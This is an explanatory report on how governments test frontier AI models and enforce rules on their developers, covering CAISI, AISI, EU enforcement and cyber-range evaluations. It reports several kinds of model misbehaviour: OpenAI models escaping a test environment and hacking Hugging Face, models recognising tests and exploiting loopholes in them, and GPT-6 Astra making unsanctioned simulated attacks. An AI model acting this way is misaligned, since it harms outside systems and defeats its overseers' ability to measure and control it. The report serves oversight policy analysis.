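# Government capacity to evaluate frontier AI models and enforce rules on their developers

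## What a regulator must be able to do

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, find flaws in it and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to test these models, and the European Union and some US states have passed laws that impose safety duties on the companies. How useful those laws are depends on whether governments can tell if the companies are obeying them.

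A car safety regulator can test the products it regulates. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how the US road-safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data, publishes it and prescribes national standards. The agency can get a car because cars are on sale, and a car crumples the same way whether or not it is being tested. But a frontier model may stay on its developer's own computers for months, and it may behave differently under test.

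### Some terms

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the class by capability, without a fixed amount of training compute (the computation used to make a model). The EU's 2024 AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which developers must report a model to the authorities. A regulator can check a compute figure against a developer's records before anyone has tested the model, but the figure is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A definition based on capability is more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

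An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives representative examples: whether a model would help someone commit cybercrime or make a weapon, whether its protections hold up under attack, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. These protections, called safeguards, include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. Evaluators often want safeguards switched off to find out what the model could do if someone got past them.

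Developers run most evaluations themselves and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many also set and commit to their own capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which extra precautions are supposed to apply. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has levels called "High" and "Critical". The UK government observed in a 2023 paper that most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that no government or other outsider could verify the results.

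### Five tasks

To avoid relying on the developer's word, a public body must be able to do five things, roughly in this order: learn that a model exists, get access to it, measure it, judge the result against a standard, and compel a change and check that the developer made it. Each step went wrong at least once in 2026.

**Learning that the model exists.** *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk. But a model can cause harm before release, when it may be unclear whether the Act applies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. A New York Times report, carried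 by The Indian Express in September, describes enforcement in this case as murky because the breach happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research and tests before a model's release in Europe. The exemption is part of the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

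A regulator must be able to get access to the models it evaluates. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to vetted institutions, saying it was too good at finding security flaws for general release. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, a spokesman admitted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In late May the company proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access followed, complicated by White House restrictions on foreign users. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release, which shows how much access still depended on the developer.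 The level of access can also vary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, and different configurations can give different results.

**Measuring.** A regulator with access to a model may still evaluate it incorrectly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even a model that does neither is hard to score when it acts as an agent, taking many steps on its own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the booking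 exists at the end, so they would pass an agent that got the right ticket but made a huge mistake on the way.

**Judging against a standard.** A regulator can't judge a model by its test score until someone has decided which scores are unacceptable. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order, EO 14409, set up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with any model above the threshold before trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise outside the process to catch an error. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but had still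 not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given model passed or what passing would mean.

**Compelling a change and checking it.** Also in September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press found that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did. The EU has stronger formal powers, but The Next Web thought it unclear what would happen if ENISA's tests found a serious problem. A regulator that orders a developer to fix a model must also test the repaired version to know whether the fix worked. When ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already moved on to Mythos 5.1, which had different safeguards. ENISA did not get the newer version, and according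 to Bloomberg's source, neither did the UK's testing institute.

### Technical capacity and formal power

The five tasks require technical capacity and formal power. Technical capacity is the staff, skills, computing, access and time that a public body needs to judge a model for itself. Formal power is the legal authority to demand information, order a change or impose a penalty. Measuring a model depends almost entirely on capacity, while compelling a developer to act depends almost entirely on power. A regulator can get access through either a legal demand or the developer's goodwill. The three most important public bodies have very different mixes of capacity and power.

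By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under agreements that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes as voluntary. That autumn, it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on NIST's website. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before release with its own technical staff, but its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing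 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is still building the secure environments where it plans to test models itself.

A body that can evaluate models but has no legal power over developers can only ask them to address the dangerous faults it finds. That may work. CAISI says its agreements support voluntary product improvements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. But developers can also refuse to cooperate when cooperation is voluntary. If a body has legal power but lacks technical expertise, it can order a company to document in detail how it tested a model, but must then find someone who can judge whether the tests were any good.

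### Why rivals care whether anyone checks

Suppose two companies each have a model nearly ready, and a rule requires three weeks of safety tests before release. A company that expects its rival to run the tests doesn't fall behind by running them too. But if it expects the rival to skip them, complying could put it three weeks behind, so it has a reason to skip them as well. The rule slows the race only if it leads each company to expect the other to comply, and for that both must believe that somebody would notice a breach.

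OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers the case where a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI would then keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. A company's precautions thus depend partly on its view of a rival's precautions, and it has little evidence for that view. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but the *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of findings from the international safety report, calls the commitments difficult to verify externally.

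The same worry also arises between states. The Indian Express reports that after a meeting of the Commission's leadership on 4 September, members were asking whether tighter rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not tighten theirs too. Even a competent regulator in Brussels can reassure a company only about the rivals it is able to inspect.

### Three views of what is missing

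People who want frontier AI overseen disagree about where the trouble lies.

Some hold that technical capacity is the main limit on regulators, and Europe is their strongest example. The AI Act passed in 2024 and its enforcement powers over frontier models took effect in August 2026, but on this view Brussels lacks people who can examine such a model and find what its developer missed. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the responsible unit small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators "thinner still". If that is right, more money would help only slowly, because there are too few experts to hire and the models change while new experts are being trained. The work is also getting harder, if Bengio and colleagues are right that models can recognise tests. Even with an excellent statute, on this view, the regulator would have to trust developers'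 system cards because it couldn't check them.

Others reply that a government gains capacity when its legislature decides to fund it. Britain announced its institute, AISI, in November 2023, with no comparable state body to copy. In September 2026, within a month of GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI published an evaluation in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. In Washington, two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety testing. Five months later it was stuck, after heavy lobbying and because colleagues preferred to wait for the midterm elections. A shortage of engineers played no part in the delay. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) accordingly asks Congress for a new expert agency with rules to enforce. It also recounts how the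 Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government quickly found a way to act once it wanted to, though those who see capacity as the main obstacle would ask how well it understood what it was restricting.

Some would leave most of the checking to industry, with developers and private auditors doing the technical work under common rules. They argue that the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities mostly work for the companies that build the models, and that a state trying to reproduce their knowledge will always be a model or two behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Illinois will soon require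 frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

Ramzanali and Lenhart point out a weakness in this last proposal: FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency oversees and approves its work, so the model borrowed from finance depends on public authority that does not exist for AI. A developer that invites auditors can also withdraw the invitation; the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A defender of industry checking could accept this and still leave all other evaluations to auditors.

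These views predict different things. If capacity is the constraint, an office with legal powers, a proper budget and the model on its own machines should still struggle to report anything not already in the system card, and its tests should miss dangers that surface later. If will is the constraint, competence should grow soon after the money and authority arrive, and where they do not arrive, good findings should lead to no action. The case for industry would be stronger if auditors published results that a developer disliked and kept their access, or if government testers with full access mostly confirmed what the companies had reported.

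In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a regulator gained access to a model because of its legal powers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before August, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. ENISA had the model less than six weeks after those powers began. The timing suggests that the powers led to access, but members of the European Parliament had also been pressing for it since May, and the Commission has not said whether any of this pressure led to the agreement.

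## The US and UK testing institutes

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced an institute to test advanced AI models, but neither gave its institute legal power over the companies that build them. By the summer of 2026, American developers' system cards listed faults that AISI, the British institute, had found in their models. CAISI, the American one, had no permanent director that autumn, and the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Since both institutes lack formal power, something else must explain the difference between them.

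### The American institute under two presidents

The Commerce Department created the US institute at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt voluntarily. NIST is not a regulator, so the new institute, like NIST, had to rely on companies' cooperation.

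Under Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. No law required either company to sign or to remain in its agreement.

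President Trump's administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He wanted CAISI to evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. NIST (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, so on paper CAISI now also served the companies it tested.

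The testing itself seems to have changed less. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told the newsletter Transformer that CAISI had kept testing frontier models as it had since its creation (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, July 2026). CAISI also published evaluations of Chinese models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two in its footnotes, a September 2025 report on shortcomings and risks in DeepSeek's models and a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

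CAISI also helps others measure AI for themselves. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a system without exposing confidential data, and another with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, on how to evaluate AI. CAISI also asked for public comment on draft practices for automated benchmark tests and started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

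In May 2026 CAISI, which had by then completed its 40-odd evaluations, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing both before and after release. They also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that they could not show to a company's staff. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This gives CAISI, a small office, access to weapons experts it could not afford to hire.

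Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Transformer reports that by the end of May the Commerce Department had removed the part of its website that described the three agreements, without saying why, so outsiders lost an official account of what the companies had agreed to. The testing apparently continued, because in July Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still listed Microsoft and xAI among the developers that CAISI worked with, alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

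In the autumn, CAISI took "super intelligence" into its name, its second renaming under Trump. The Associated Press explains that the phrase is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST had also retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September 2026. CAISI would still need an act of Congress to gain authority over developers.

### Three heads in four months

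In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was gone within days, and accounts differ on how it happened. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Mitchell's sources in and around the department told her that Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department picked somebody else and thanked him for his willingness to serve. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that August that the administration had ousted Burns and that many blamed its hostility to Anthropic (Khanna 2026).

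Whichever version is right, the episode gives the people CAISI most needs a reason to stay away. Experts in drawing out a frontier model's abilities usually learned the skill at one of a few companies, and a past job at the wrong one may be enough to end an appointment in its first week.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. That is possible, but in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring, and the version of its statement that Mitchell quotes doesn't mention a temporary appointment.

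Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director of CAISI. He had been sworn in as director of NIST less than three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found that it still had not done so. An acting director who also runs NIST can keep the tests going, but he has less time to argue for CAISI when other parts of the government want its work or authority, as several did in the summer of 2026.

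### The halt to published assessments

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put its new executive order on AI security into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI could continue to evaluate models and share the results with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

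The Journal's sources linked the instruction to worries that people might misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration had some reason for caution, because a detailed public account of what a model can do in those fields could guide attackers. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He agreed that advanced models raised real security problems and praised the National Security Agency's (NSA) expertise, but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that publishing improves everyone's testing, because companies and independent researchers build on published evaluations, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American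 businesses avoid unsafe products.

His second reason points to a weakness in the case for secrecy. The assessments Budd cites are of Chinese models. So are the two named in NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, which cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NDTV describes these models as open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. A report on such a model reveals much less than a report on an unreleased American one. A narrower order could have withheld dangerous details and allowed the rest to be published.

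It is unclear how complete the halt was. In his August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The accompanying press release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), refers to CAISI's "latest" output when describing the missing material, which suggests that CAISI was still publishing some reports without that section. By November the Associated Press was reporting, without qualification, that publication had ended.

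Some of the work has reached the public through a partner, the company Scale, which in late October published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Other people can run the test, but it does not reveal what CAISI found when it tested a particular company's model, which a rival developer, a customer or a member of Congress would want to know.

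### Closer to the president

CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has become more involved in running it. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, including a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

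Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, was worried about the administration's wider AI appointments. He thought they framed model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

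Others reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Kratsios, one of the two men they would report to, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

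Events earlier in 2026 give this reply some weight. An office's independence does the public little good if nobody consults it. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer, although Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the models could do and his office had apparently tested one of them days before. The decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV notes that the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

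Still, the new arrangement gives CAISI influence inside the White House but not independence from it. Cairncross helped to stop CAISI's public reports, and under the plan he would be one of the officials its senior people answer to. If a test went badly for a company that the president favoured, CAISI's staff could warn higher-ranking officials than before, but outsiders would not know what the warning was or whether anyone had softened it on the way up. Published reports would let them check, so the June halt makes the change in reporting lines more serious.

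### How Britain built AISI

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Ministers wanted the unit to work something like a start-up inside government. They freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure and opened its technical posts to most nationalities so that it could recruit quickly from AI companies and universities. AISI's founding paper listed its tasks as testing models, doing research and sharing information.

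In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. Four months later the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming CAISI. CAISI went through leadership turmoil in 2026, but the British name change did not lead to anything similar.

Transformer describes close links between AISI and the centre of government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The director's career gave the security services a reason to trust the institute.

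These links resemble what the White House says it wants for CAISI, and a British critic could raise the same objection to them. A prime minister who disliked a finding could easily complain to AISI about it. The difference so far is that AISI has continued to publish its findings, including an unflattering evaluation of GPT-6 Astra.

AISI still cannot compel developers to do anything. In July 2026 Transformer described it as lacking direct regulatory powers. It can share its findings with public bodies that do regulate, and Transformer says the institute's work feeds into their regimes, but a company that refused to give it a model would not break any AISI rule. No statute protects the institute either, so a future government could shrink or close it without asking Parliament. For now AISI depends on ministers' support and on voluntary access from developers, most of which are American.

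### Whose findings reach the developers

Whether developers report a testing body's findings is a rough measure of its influence. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer also reports that AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss. The absence of CAISI findings is surprising because both companies are American, which should give CAISI easier access than AISI.

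The comparison is also narrow. Developers write their own system cards and choose what to include. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and a weakness it found there might never appear in a public document. So CAISI's absence from two cards does not prove that it found nothing.

Earlier evidence suggests that CAISI can find faults that matter. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In the same post OpenAI credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes in the product. These are the "voluntary product improvements" mentioned in NIST's release. Neither institute could have ordered them, but OpenAI agreed that it had a problem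 and could fix it with little effort.

It would be more telling if a developer delayed a release or gave up a profitable feature because one of the institutes had objected, but Transformer's account of the system cards includes no such example. AISI's access also has limits. If it never received Mythos 5.1, as Bloomberg's source said, it could not check whether the new safeguards were better than the old ones.

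AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff, which accounts for part of the difference. Talent at the top is probably not a factor. Transformer says that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But AISI has also had a government that let it publish and gave its people a way to be heard. Transformer points out that no law makes federal officials or AI companies heed CAISI. The same is true of AISI, yet more people in Britain seem to listen. That fits the view that political will matters more than capacity, although AISI's larger staff makes it hard to separate the two.

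Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the largest companies are being encouraged to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators, and asked what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge, which private testers often lack the clearances to see. Another is that a public body has no commercial reason to please a client, though this is of little use if its superiors will not let it report what it finds.

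### Where to put CAISI

Several proposals in Congress would make CAISI's position more secure or move it. The furthest along is H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, FedScoop reports. It appears to be the bill Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act.

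CAISI now manages the voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. Congress has not codified any of these duties, so an unfriendly administration could take them away. The bill would make that harder and raise CAISI's budget a little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expects that under the bill CAISI could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Stability might also help it recruit.

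Establishing CAISI in law would solve only some of the problems it had in 2026. A law can stop an administration from abolishing an office, but it protects the director only if it also limits the reasons for removal. It would have prevented the June halt only if it had required CAISI to publish. Developers could still refuse a test. AISI has managed without a statute, which suggests that legal status matters most when the people in charge do not want the office to succeed.

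The case for leaving CAISI in NIST rests on NIST's reputation. In April 2026, a group of House members asked for more funding and argued that NIST's impartiality and skill in measurement science suited it to lead the government's work on AI systems (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Budd likewise called its experts a trusted resource for American AI companies. A developer may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if the office testing it cannot punish the developer for the results.

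The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, but CAISI may find faults that delay a product. H.R. 9363 therefore calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether CAISI needs more authority.

A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would settle part of that question immediately. Their Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST, keep it in Commerce and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, so CAISI's new power would be almost entirely over the auditors. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the draft by July, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause overriding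 state AI laws.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, according to two people who spoke to Transformer about talks in the science committee. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department has diplomatic expertise, which would help with international agreements, and the War Department has expertise in how armed forces might use the models. All three would be less concerned with commercial growth than Commerce is, but they would bring their own priorities, and a military department might be even less inclined to publish.

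The American AI Security Act would give the most important tests to the NSA instead. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules. Before releasing a powerful model, or one with substantial changes, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

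This would combine capacity and power, which neither CAISI nor AISI does. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has the clearances, and it knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone. Its weakness is the one Toh identified, since an intelligence agency would be making decisions of great public consequence largely in secret. The bill also lets developers release a model if the government does not finish its review in time, so an understaffed reviewer would be unable to use its legal power.

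None of these bills had become law when Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. H.R. 9363 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, when its Republican sponsor will be in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Obernolte and might go ahead without him. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and it would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

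## How a government team tests a frontier model

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA only weeks to determine whether a new model could enable a serious cyberattack. AISI has studied nearly the same question since 2023. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10.

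The doubled success rate doesn't establish that the model improved. The meaning of the two figures depends on decisions AISI made before the first attempt and on the small number of attempts.

### The question and the model

Evaluators first choose a harm and define it in terms they can observe. For The Last Ones, AISI asked whether a model that already had access to a poorly defended network could take it over without human help. Framing such a question requires knowledge of how real attacks unfold, for which AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

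People often mistake a narrow test result for the answer to a broader question. The Last Ones does not test whether a model can break in from outside, or how much it would help a skilled criminal. AISI's December 2026 test did not measure help to human attackers either, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This omission matters because a model that fails to complete an attack alone could still save a criminal weeks of work.

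The evaluators and the developer then agree on which version to test. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. AISI's May results came from a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. So evaluators need engineers who can record exactly what the team received, including which safeguards were on. Without that record, people may assume a result applies to every version sold under the same name.

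Open-weight models make this step easy, because evaluators can keep a fixed copy. CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 needed no agreement with the Chinese companies that made them. Choosing a fair comparison is the difficult part. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a leading open-weight model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on short cyber tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on simulated networks. An evaluator who used only the short tasks would have reported a smaller gap between open-weight models and the frontier. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

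### Building the tasks

AISI has a suite of short tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of these tasks, in four tiers of difficulty. AISI also builds ranges, such as The Last Ones, which are simulated networks where a model must link many such actions over hours. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level short tasks but finished The Last Ones in fewer than a third of its attempts, so skill at individual steps did not guarantee that it could combine them.

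Building a range takes security engineers who can construct a realistic network and check that a solution exists. Zero Energy, the range AISI used in December, took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

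Even carefully built tests can have flaws. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected parts of the network that AISI had meant them to break into. A task can also measure something other than what its designers intended. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

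A model's training data sometimes includes the answers to a test. OpenAI worried that this had happened with ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a replacement the company built from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Outside evaluators can also write new tasks, but they cannot search the training data for the old ones unless the company lets them.

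### Finding out how people would do

A model's score is hard to interpret until evaluators know how difficult the tasks are for people. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It uses these times to calculate the length of task each model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, under AISI's usual restrictions, that length was 16 minutes.

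In biology and chemistry, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' test scores with those of human experts. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Frontier models have since far surpassed the biology score. These questions test knowledge, and a person who can answer them may still be unable to do the experiment, so AISI runs separate tests on writing laboratory protocols and solving problems at the bench.

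Timing people on a task requires scarce specialists who will spend hours on it. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. If the people it timed were unusually slow, the models look more capable than they are.

### Getting the model to show its full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to do as well as it can. Evaluators write the instructions, give the model software tools and limit how long it can work. They usually measure that limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

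AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. On its short tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. This cap makes the tests understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

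Evaluators need experience with the newest models. Those who lack it tend to underestimate a model, and a government may then relax when it should not. AISI acknowledges that better tools, larger budgets or a person steering the model could each have improved its December results, so it treats those results as a minimum.

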